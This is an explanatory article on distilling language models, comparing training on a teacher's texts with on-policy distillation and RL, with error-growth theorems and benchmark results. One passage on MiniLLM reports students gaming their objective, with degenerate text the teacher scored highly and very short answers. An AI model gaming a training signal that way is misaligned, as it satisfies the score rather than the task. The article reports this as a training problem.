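# Imitation-based distillation and a student model's ability to learn from its own experience

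## What is imitation-based distillation said to leave out?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually has fewer parameters and so costs less to run, and the aim is to keep as much of the teacher's ability as the smaller model can hold. Developers also use distillation to merge several specialist models into one, or to build in a behaviour that a model would otherwise show only with extra text in its prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). In the simplest form, which is common with large language models, the teacher writes answers to many prompts and the student learns to predict those answers piece by piece.

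Critics object that a student trained on such a fixed record learns to copy the teacher but not to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning beyond Teacher* that the student imitates the teacher's behaviour instead of learning from rewards for its own actions, and so may fail to adapt and generalise from its own experience when it meets similar problems in use. This argument combines several objections, some of which could be right while others are wrong, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

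### Four ways to train a student

A language model answers a prompt such as "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its state at each step is everything it conditions on: the prompt, the tokens written so far and, if it uses tools, whatever the tools have returned. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next token in each state. Running the policy from the prompt to the end of the answer produces a rollout, and the number of steps in it, T, is the horizon.

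Suppose the teacher's rollout is "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11". The student adds first and writes "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21". The rollouts differ at the first token ("2" versus "5"), and after that the student is in states that do not appear in the teacher's rollout.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to predict the next token of given example texts. Write $\pi^*$ for the teacher's policy, $\pi_\theta$ for the student's, $y_t$ for the token at step t and $s_t$ for the state before it. SFT on teacher outputs then adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

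$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher.}$$

Imitation-based distillation is a form of behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of an expert's actions from recorded rollouts. The loss on each token is higher when the student assigned that token a lower probability.

SFT uses only the token that the teacher wrote at each position. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student to match all of them, for instance 0.99 on "2" and 0.01 on "5" at the start of the answer. This gives the student a richer signal at each position. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled teacher texts give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and lead to the same objective. Both methods are off-policy distillation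 when the training texts are the teacher's own rollouts, because those rollouts come from a policy other than the one being trained.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own rollouts. For example, the student might write "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21". The teacher processes this text without writing any of its own, and at every position the training program moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed a general form of the method in which a single setting fixes the share of student-written text, from none to all.

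Reinforcement learning (RL) also starts from the student's own rollout but scores it by its outcome. A checker marks 21 as wrong, and the update makes the whole rollout less likely. RL maximises the expected reward $r(x, y)$ for answers y that the student writes to prompts x, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Thinking Machines, whose own example also ends in a wrong 21, points out a weakness of this signal. The student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

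### Two measures of the gap between teacher and student

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric, so there are two versions. In a state s, with a running over the possible next tokens,

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}.$$

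Forward KL weights each log-ratio by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student misses something the teacher would do. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so it is large when the student does something the teacher would not.

Two invented cases, each with two possible opening tokens, illustrate the difference. In the first, the teacher opens its answer with "2" or "Multiply" equally often, and both openings lead to 11, but the student opens with "2" 99% of the time. Forward KL, with natural logarithms, is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614. In the second, the teacher opens with "2" 99% of the time and "5" 1% of the time, but the student uses each equally often.

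| Case | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student drops one of the teacher's two openings | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student often uses an opening the teacher avoids | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In this example, reverse KL is larger for the habit that makes the student get the answer wrong, and forward KL is larger for a harmless loss of variety. This is a coincidence of the example, because neither formula has a term for whether the answer is 11.

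The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL stretches the student across both peaks and puts probability between them, where the teacher has little. Minimising reverse KL makes the student cover one peak and miss the other. SFT minimises forward KL, because its loss, averaged over the teacher's texts, equals forward KL plus a constant. On-policy distillation can use either. Agarwal and colleagues write their basic version with forward KL, and Thinking Machines uses reverse KL.

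### "Off-policy" and "imitation" are different properties

Yang and colleagues say the major drawback of ordinary distillation is that it is off-policy, and they explain this by saying that the student imitates instead of learning from rewards. These are two separate complaints, one about where the rollouts come from and the other about what the training signal measures.

| Who wrote the rollout | Signal: agreement with the teacher | Signal: the outcome |
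|---|---|---|
| Teacher | SFT on teacher outputs; matching full next-token probabilities | RL from recorded rollouts and their rewards |
| Student | On-policy distillation | RL as usually practised |

Some developers remove the teacher's wrong answers before SFT. This method falls between the two cells of the top row, because the rollouts are selected by outcome but the student still learns by copying them.

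On-policy distillation trains the student on its own outputs, but Agarwal and colleagues still present it as imitation learning, with an expert available to answer questions. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) stress that its objective is still to match the teacher, whether or not that helps the student succeed. A teacher may prefer a step from which it can finish the problem but the student cannot, and a student with a valid solution of its own is penalized for departing from the teacher's.

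Thinking Machines sorts the methods differently, by whether the signal is dense (one score per token) or sparse (one per rollout). On-policy distillation then appears to combine the best of SFT and RL. This is a fair point about efficiency, but a dense signal can still fail to measure success, as the arithmetic problem shows. With reverse KL, a common form of the update gives each token the student wrote a score of $\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. If the student opened with "5" at probability 0.5 where the teacher had 0.01, the score is ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.9, which strongly pushes the student away from the token where the solution went wrong. The final "21" scores close to zero, because after "7 × 3 =" the teacher would write 21 too. Thinking Machines reports the same pattern in a student's solution to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan: the teacher's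 scores penalised the phrases that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer.

There is a complication, which is that the line between the two columns can be redrawn in algebra. Yang and colleagues take the reverse-KL objective and add and subtract the log-probability of any third model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

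The right-hand side has the form of an RL objective, a reward minus a penalty for drift. On-policy distillation is therefore RL in which the reward is how much more probable a text is under the teacher than under the third model. That reward still measures the teacher's preference. The columns differ in where the reward comes from, which the choice of algorithm does not determine.

### The four claims

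With those distinctions in hand, the argument against imitation-based distillation comes to four claims.

1. Unfamiliar states: the student never trains in the situations that its own errors create.
2. Missing information: the student cannot see why the teacher acted, and so misreads its own actions.
3. Missing outcomes: nothing in training tells the student whether what it did worked.
4. Missing learning process: the student copies what the teacher had learned, and not how the teacher learned it.

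Thinking Machines illustrates the problem of unfamiliar states with chess. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play superb moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades every move from blunder to brilliant. In the arithmetic problem, a student that has written "5 + 2 = 7" should notice the mistake and start again, but a teacher that never makes the mistake never demonstrates how to recover from it. One early mistake may therefore lead to states in which further mistakes are more likely (compounding error). Agarwal and colleagues and Song and Zheng make the same criticism, which is the main motive for on-policy distillation. The criticism depends on the teacher's examples being free of mistakes, because a teacher that sometimes makes a mistake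 and corrects it in writing does provide examples of recovery.

The claim about missing information comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind. Its smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, treats that pick like the expert's, and concludes with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half. In a conversational version, an imagined fast-food assistant announces cheeseburgers, the customer says the menu is tacos, and the assistant later announces cheeseburgers again because it takes its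 own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

Unlike in the chess comparison, the model here has copied the recordings without error, so more recordings of the same kind would not help. The problem arises only when a hidden fact guided the teacher. "5 + 2 × 3" involves no such fact, unless the teacher worked from an answer key that the student will not have. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that observations often contain enough information to reveal the hidden fact, which limits the problem.

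In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation leaves out outcomes when it is used to train language agents, models that act on websites or through software tools. An agent trained by SFT on expert demonstrations does not interact with its environment during training. If it learns to book flights from successful bookings, it never finds out what the page shows after someone enters an invalid date. An outcome can be a verdict, such as a reward for a completed booking, or simply what happened next, such as the error message. Zhang and colleagues care about both, but their remedy uses only what happened next, because many websites give no reliable verdict. In the arithmetic problem, the only outcome the environment returns is the checker's verdict.

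The RL researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) defend a much broader version of this claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They grant that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can exceed the human level in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions are not in existing human data. They add that if a human judge rates an agent's actions without waiting for the consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that the judge undervalues. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* discusses their essay alongside Sutton's 2019 argument that the largest advances in AI came from machines that improve themselves with massive computation, not from human insight.

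The original argument is about human data, so applying it to a model's outputs takes some care. A teacher's token probabilities are also a rating given before the consequences are known, so the reasoning about ceilings seems to apply to them too. But a small student typically starts far below its teacher, so a ceiling at the teacher's level may not limit it for a long time. Whatever the student's level, there is still the concern that a model with no practice in acting and seeing the results will be bad at using results when it gets them.

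The remaining claim is that a rollout leaves out the teacher's learning process. A teacher that writes "2 × 3 = 6" has already learned the order of operations, and the text doesn't include the failed attempts and parameter changes that got it there. On the strongest version of the claim, even a record that included them would pose a problem, because a student with frozen parameters would have to reproduce, using only its working state, what the teacher achieved by changing its parameters over a very long course of training.

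How much the claim rules out depends on what counts as learning. Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they accept adaptation by any means. That includes in-context learning, where a model improves within one episode by using the prompt and the text so far, while its parameters stay fixed. A student whose parameters are frozen after training might well have gained this ability by copying a teacher that has it. Continual learning, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill over a long period of use, is harder, but distillation is not the only possible reason a student might lack it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes today's AI systems in general as static after deployment, because their parameters do not change with experience, even though retrieval and prompting can change how they behave. A model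 trained by RL and then frozen has the same limitation. The claim therefore counts against distillation in particular only if copying leaves a student worse at learning than other kinds of training would.

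## How do small copying errors grow when the student acts alone?

A student that copies its teacher almost perfectly in the situations the teacher gets into can still do much worse when its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states. Ross and Bagnell, two robotics researchers, showed mathematically in 2010 that in the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the length of the task. More recent work shows that this worst case depends on conditions that the early analysis did not separate out, and that some of those conditions hold when a small model copies a large one.

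### The quadratic bound

Give each step of a rollout a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a spoiled token and 0 for a good one, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ runs for T steps. Let ε be the student's error rate on the teacher's rollouts, meaning the probability, averaged over the T steps, that the student picks a different action from the teacher in a state that the teacher reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

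$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The argument is short if the teacher always picks the same action in a given state. Let the student act, and at every step compare its action with the one the teacher would have taken. Until they first disagree, the student is on a path that the teacher would also have followed, so its errors there occur at the rate measured on the teacher's rollouts. Write $\varepsilon_i$ for that rate at step i. The chance that the student has left the teacher's path by step t is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After that the training data give no information about what the student will do, so the proof charges it the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. The extra cost is therefore at most

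$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) \;\le\; T\,(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) \;=\; T \cdot T\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can ruin.

Take an answer of 1,000 tokens and a student that errs on one token in 1,000. If it never recovers from its first error, token t is good only when the student has made no error so far, which has probability $0.999^t$. The expected number of spoiled tokens is

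$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 368.$$

If a student has a 0.001 chance of error at each of 1,000 tokens and recovers at the next token, it spoils an average of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 token. A student that takes 20 tokens to recover spoils about 19. These students have the same error rate on the teacher's texts, so a test on those texts would not show the difference.

In a 100-token answer, the student that never recovers spoils about 4.9 tokens on average. Making the answer ten times longer multiplies that number by about 75, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. The growth has to slow eventually, because a student cannot spoil more tokens than it writes. At 1,000 tokens, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is already 1,000, the length of the whole answer, so it gives no information.

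Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

or about 284 for the numbers above. This is the formula one gets if an error turns every later output from right to wrong until a second error happens to turn them back. So quadratic growth doesn't require that the student never recover. It is enough that the student recovers only by luck.

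### DAgger: asking the teacher about the student's states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works as follows.

1. Record some of the teacher's rollouts and train a first student on them.
2. Let the current student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier training data, and train a new student on the whole collection.
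5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and keep the student that does best in validation.

In the arithmetic problem from the previous section, the third step is to ask the teacher what to write after "5 + 2 = 7". A good teacher might write "wait, multiplication comes first". On-policy distillation descends from this method, but it uses next-token probabilities instead of a single recommended action.

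The benefit depends on how much one wrong action costs if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Let u be the largest such cost, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the student's error rate in the states that the student itself reaches. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

The argument uses a series of mixed rollouts in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher finishes. Raising t from 0 to T turns a pure teacher rollout into a pure student rollout, replacing one teacher action with a student action at each step. Each replacement matters only if the two actions differ, and then it worsens the result by at most u. Adding up the effects of all T replacements gives the bound.

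If the teacher can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the damage grows in proportion to T. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. For example, u is small for a misspelt word in a proof, but it may be very large when an agent deletes the wrong file, and later advice from the teacher won't reduce it.

The two bounds use different error rates. Song and Zheng point out that querying the teacher helps only if the student also keeps its error low in the states it visits. These include strange half-finished answers that the teacher would never write, and a small student may have trouble learning to handle them in addition to everything else. DAgger's guarantee reflects this, because its error term is the loss of the best single policy on the states collected across all rounds. That term stays large if the student's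 model class contains no policy that does well on all of those states.

A result about online learning explains why DAgger works. Each new student produces new states, so the training data keep shifting. A "no-regret" learner's average loss over many such rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. DAgger scores each student on the states that student produced, so a low average loss means that at least one student does well in its own states. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

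The theory also assumes that the teacher reliably provides good actions in any state, but a language model may not do so when it has to continue the student's muddled reasoning. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the student-written text before it gets longer.

### The same worry about language models

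Language-model researchers use the terms exposure bias and error amplification for this mismatch between training on given text and continuing from the model's own output. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, so the analysis above applies to it too. They note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that the problem is a fundamental limitation of models that generate one token at a time.

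The worked example makes that speculation sound plausible, since an error rate of 0.001 per token seems good but still ruins more than a third of the answer. But the result depends on the error rate staying the same as the answer gets longer, and the example gives no reason why it should.

### Why quadratic growth need not appear

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how the student's error depends on the length of the rollouts it trains on. Their result for a deterministic teacher needs the following assumptions.

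- The student's model class contains the teacher's policy, so that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher exactly (realizability).
- Training finds the policy in that class with the lowest log loss, which is the SFT loss from the previous section.
- The data are n independent, complete rollouts of the teacher.
- The total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and some number R.

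Write $G(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy, and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies in the class, treated as finite for simplicity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained student satisfies

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

T does not appear in this formula, but it can enter through R or $|\Pi|$. R is 1 at any length if a checker marks only the final answer, but if every good token earns a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. The size of the policy class, $|\Pi|$, need not grow with T when every step uses the same parameters, as in today's transformer language models. It does grow if each step has a separate policy, and the quadratic dependence can then return.

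For illustration, suppose the logarithm is 100 and the developer has 80,000 teacher rollouts. The student's success rate is then within one percentage point of the teacher's, whether the answers are 100 tokens long or 10,000.

This is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, but it shows that holding ε fixed while T grows is an odd assumption. The log losses on a rollout's tokens sum to the negative log-probability that the student chooses all of the teacher's actions, so minimising them fits the teacher's distribution over complete rollouts. More data then reduces the probability that the student deviates anywhere in the rollout, and if the deviations are spread evenly, the error rate per token is lower in longer rollouts. In the worked example, a student with ε = 0.001 deviates in about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers. Keeping ε at 0.001 means assuming that the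 student gets much worse at copying whole answers as they get longer.

A loss that only counts mismatched actions doesn't have this property, even when there are only two policies to choose from.

The proof also has to move from the teacher's states to the student's without introducing a second factor of T. This works because the probability that teacher and student agree at every step is the same whichever of them is acting. If they never disagree during a rollout, both would take the same actions throughout it.

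Language-model teachers usually sample tokens at random, and the guarantee for random teachers is weaker. The gap then shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so making the gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rollouts. When R is fixed, the guarantee still does not depend on T.

Foster and colleagues also prove a result that weakens the general case for DAgger. In some problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, no method, interactive or not, improves on the rate of the offline bound, even though every mistake is easy to repair. Under their assumptions, querying the teacher has no general advantage in how error grows with task length, though it can still help in particular cases.

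In their experiments, the gap between student and teacher did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. The gap grew in a task where a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer. In all of these experiments the student had the same architecture as the teacher, which guarantees that it can represent the teacher's policy (realizability), so the results provide little evidence about small students.

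### A student too small to copy exactly

Distillation into a smaller model is more likely to violate realizability than any other assumption, because the smaller model usually cannot reproduce the larger one in every state.

Without realizability, length matters again. Foster and colleagues show that for behaviour cloning with the mismatch-counting loss, the bound gains a term of R × T × (the lowest error rate any policy in the class can reach), which more data cannot remove, and that this bound is tight in general. They also show that the log loss still gives a bound without T if the best student is close to the teacher under a much stricter measure, which heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to something the teacher does.

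Rohatgi and colleagues study the log loss. They measure the gap between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole rollouts, which is zero when the distributions are identical. They show that next-token prediction, even with unlimited data, can select a student whose distance from the teacher is about T times that of the best student in the class, where T is the number of tokens in a rollout. For a task with a single mark between 0 and 1, a factor of T in this distance corresponds to a factor of up to about √T in the guarantee on the expected mark, or roughly 32 for 1,000 tokens, which is milder than quadratic growth.

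In principle, a different training method avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities of whole rollouts, but it is computationally impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each token must sometimes lose a factor proportional to T. This includes some interactive methods, such as a predecessor of DAgger that trains one policy per step, so querying the teacher does not always avoid the problem. I wouldn't rely heavily on this last theorem.

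In the problem used to prove this, the best student is within $2^{-T}$ of the teacher, so even $T$ times that distance is negligible.

Interaction can help a small student even when the task is short. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but the right response to any first action is simple. A student with only recordings has to learn the complicated rule, because the recordings show no other way to complete the task. A student that can query the teacher can get the first step wrong and learn how to correct for it at the second.

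In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) consider a student that may be unable to represent the teacher's policy but can represent its action values. An action value is the total reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and then letting the teacher finish. For example, a teacher might choose among ten equally good phrasings by some intricate habit. The habit is hard to copy, but to represent the action values, the student only has to learn that all ten phrasings have the same value.

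The OVI method builds the student's policy one step at a time. It runs the student up to the current step, queries the teacher for its action in the states reached, and searches for the candidate value function under which the teacher's actions beat the student's by the widest margin. It then shifts the student towards the actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. The student never observes a reward. The table shows when a manageable amount of data is enough in multi-step tasks.

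| What the student can represent | Fixed recordings | Querying the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for each action | No | No |
| The teacher's action values | No | Yes |
| The teacher's policy | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for action values and fixed recordings holds even for two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. In the worst case, the number of recordings must grow with the number of states, which is extremely large for text. A student that aims for the teacher's reward without copying its behaviour ends up in states that the teacher never visits and the recordings don't cover.

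Viano and colleagues tested this on four simple control tasks with a teacher network 64 neurons wide and students between 2 and 64 wide. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still performed well at the smallest width. DAgger's decline matters for distillation because on-policy distillation also trains the student to match the teacher's choices. The experiments therefore give much more support to combining teacher queries with a target that a small student can represent than to using queries alone.

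### A teacher that makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep realizability but drop the assumption that the teacher is noise-free. Their teacher follows a good policy most of the time, but at each step, with probability η, it draws its action from a noise distribution instead. The student's goal is to do as well as the good policy would without the noise.

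With recordings alone, the amount of data needed can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, exponentially in the horizon, because long rollouts without noise are rare. If η is 0.2, only about one rollout in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without noise, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of the late stages of a clean solution. If η is well below 1/T, most rollouts are clean and the problem largely disappears.

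When the student produces the rollouts, noise in the teacher's answers no longer determines which states come next. The answers are still sometimes wrong, but the errors do not accumulate over the rollout. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the amount of interaction then grows at most polynomially with T if the student knows the noise level and distribution. Their separate result for unknown noise requires a deterministic underlying policy and noise that is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action.

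This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, because the two results have different targets. SFT can copy a noisy teacher faithfully, but the student will then be noisy too.

The experiments compare SFT, standard on-policy distillation and a variant, NAIL, in which the student always writes its most likely token during training instead of sampling. In the first task, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest. With η = 0.2 and a teacher that wrote only random tokens after its first error, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while SFT and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million queries.

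The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. The "clean" teacher sampled normally and solved 59.89% of the problems. With this teacher, all the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT. The noise theory does not predict that result for a clean teacher, though the student's smaller size might explain it. The "noisy" teacher sampled at a high temperature, which made its choice of tokens so random that it solved none of the problems, and only one version of NAIL learned anything from it.

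The noisy runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how large its effect would be in practice, because no developer would distil from a teacher that solves nothing. They are also evidence against always preferring on-policy training, since the standard version failed along with SFT.

### Continuous actions

The worst results for offline copying come from robotics and control, where an action is a real number, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in systems that look benign, when both the expert and the learned policy are simple. For discrete tokens, by contrast, the growth is at most polynomial. (The exponential in the noisy-teacher result measures something else, namely the distance to a clean policy that did not produce the data.)

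A student that outputs continuous values, such as steering angles, will almost always deviate slightly from its teacher, whereas one that outputs tokens can match its teacher exactly. In an unstable system that multiplies each deviation by 1.1 at every step, a deviation grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in general. In other cases, more sophisticated policy representations can reduce the problem, and plain behaviour cloning avoids it when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. These results matter for distilling robot controllers, but they should not be applied to models that write text.

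### What the theorems leave open

In theory, a language model trained on a fixed record of its teacher's text need not drift further off course in unfamiliar states the longer it writes, provided it is large enough and has a clean teacher and enough rollouts. More teacher text does not always solve the problem, because a student that cannot represent its teacher may lose more as its output gets longer, however much text it trains on.

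Where a given student falls between these cases depends on quantities the theorems do not give, including how closely the best student of that size can match the teacher over whole answers, how hard a typical mistake is to repair, and how good the teacher's advice is once the student has made one.

Plotting the gap between teacher and student against answer length can mislead because longer problems tend to be harder, as in the bracket task. A widening gap may only show that the student is too small for the hard problems. A more informative test would have both models continue from the same partial answers, some written by the teacher and some by the student. If the student keeps up when continuing the teacher's partial answers but falls behind when continuing its own, where the teacher still recovers, then unfamiliar states are a likely cause of the gap.

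## What changes when the student trains on its own outputs?

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities in states the student reaches through its own mistakes, so it directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar states. In the best-known comparison, it raised a small model's maths score more than RL did, in about a tenth of the computing time. But that student had already been trained to copy a fixed set of teacher texts. The teacher's probabilities also don't directly indicate whether an answer is right.

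### One training step

Thinking Machines built its version on an ordinary RL program. Such programs often penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, and replacing the reference model with the teacher takes a one-line change.

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. The program stores the log-probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes each answer in a single pass, which yields the teacher's log-probability for the same tokens.
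3. The program subtracts one from the other, so that each token gets the score $A_t = \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$.
4. The program uses this score as the token's advantage, which in RL measures how much better an action was than expected. It moves the student's parameters in the direction $\sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which makes tokens with positive scores likelier and tokens with negative scores less likely.
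5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The average score over the student's own outputs estimates the reverse KL with its sign reversed. The earlier student opens with "2" or "5" equally often. A "5" scores −3.91 and a "2" scores ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68, so the average is −1.61, which matches the reverse KL of 1.61 in the earlier table.

The method needs prompts but no reference answers or checker. It also takes little compute, because the small student generates all the text and the large teacher only scores it. The student doesn't have to finish its answers, since every token gets its own score.

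When training scores only the token that the student wrote, a negative score makes that token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises every other token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. Suppose the student opens with "5" 60% of the time, "7" 39.9% of the time and the correct "2" only 0.1% of the time. Penalizing "5" then raises the logit of "7" 399 times as much as that of "2". Training directly reinforces "2" only when the student writes it, about once in 1,000 attempts.

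Matching the teacher's full distribution at each position avoids this problem. So does some initial training on the teacher's own texts, in which "2" is common. According to Thinking Machines, SFT makes new tokens available to the student, and reverse KL then selects among the tokens the student already has.

### Two versions from 2023

The method has two direct predecessors, both from June 2023. One is Agarwal and colleagues' Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which uses an adjustable share of student-written text. Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On average, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school arithmetic.

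Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimised the reverse KL between whole answers. This changes the score of a token to

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\pi_\theta(y_{t'} \mid s_{t'})},$$

which adds up the scores from that token to the end of the answer. A token is therefore responsible for the states it leads to as well as for itself.

This objective made training unstable because the sums varied a lot from one answer to the next. Small students also sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. And because each further token adds a negative amount on average, the student could improve its total by writing very little, or nothing at all. Gu and colleagues responded by calculating the immediate part of the score exactly, mixing the teacher's probabilities into the sampling with a 20% weight, and averaging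 the later scores instead of summing them. Human raters preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way to those from the other distillation methods, and rated them about as good as the 13-billion-parameter teacher's.

Thinking Machines set the discount factor to zero, so each token's score reflects only the teacher's agreement with that token, not with later ones. It acknowledges that counting later tokens is more mathematically correct but reports no improvement from doing so. Yang and colleagues describe a discount factor of zero as current practice.

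### How much it gains, and at what cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-phase training method for the smaller models in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. These models first learn to imitate text generated by larger Qwen3 models. They then generate their own answers, and training moves their next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

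Thinking Machines reproduces the report's comparison of this second phase with RL. The tests are AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Off-policy distillation, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
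| Off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The difference in compute is more impressive than the difference in scores. The 6.8-point gap on AIME'24 is about two problems, and the gap on GPQA-Diamond is only 2 points.

The 1,800 hours also don't include the compute used to train the teacher, which had learned through RL. According to the Qwen3 report, one stage of RL raised the 235-billion-parameter model from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME'24. The distilled model learned from a teacher that had already found good strategies, which the small model trained by RL had to find by trial and error.

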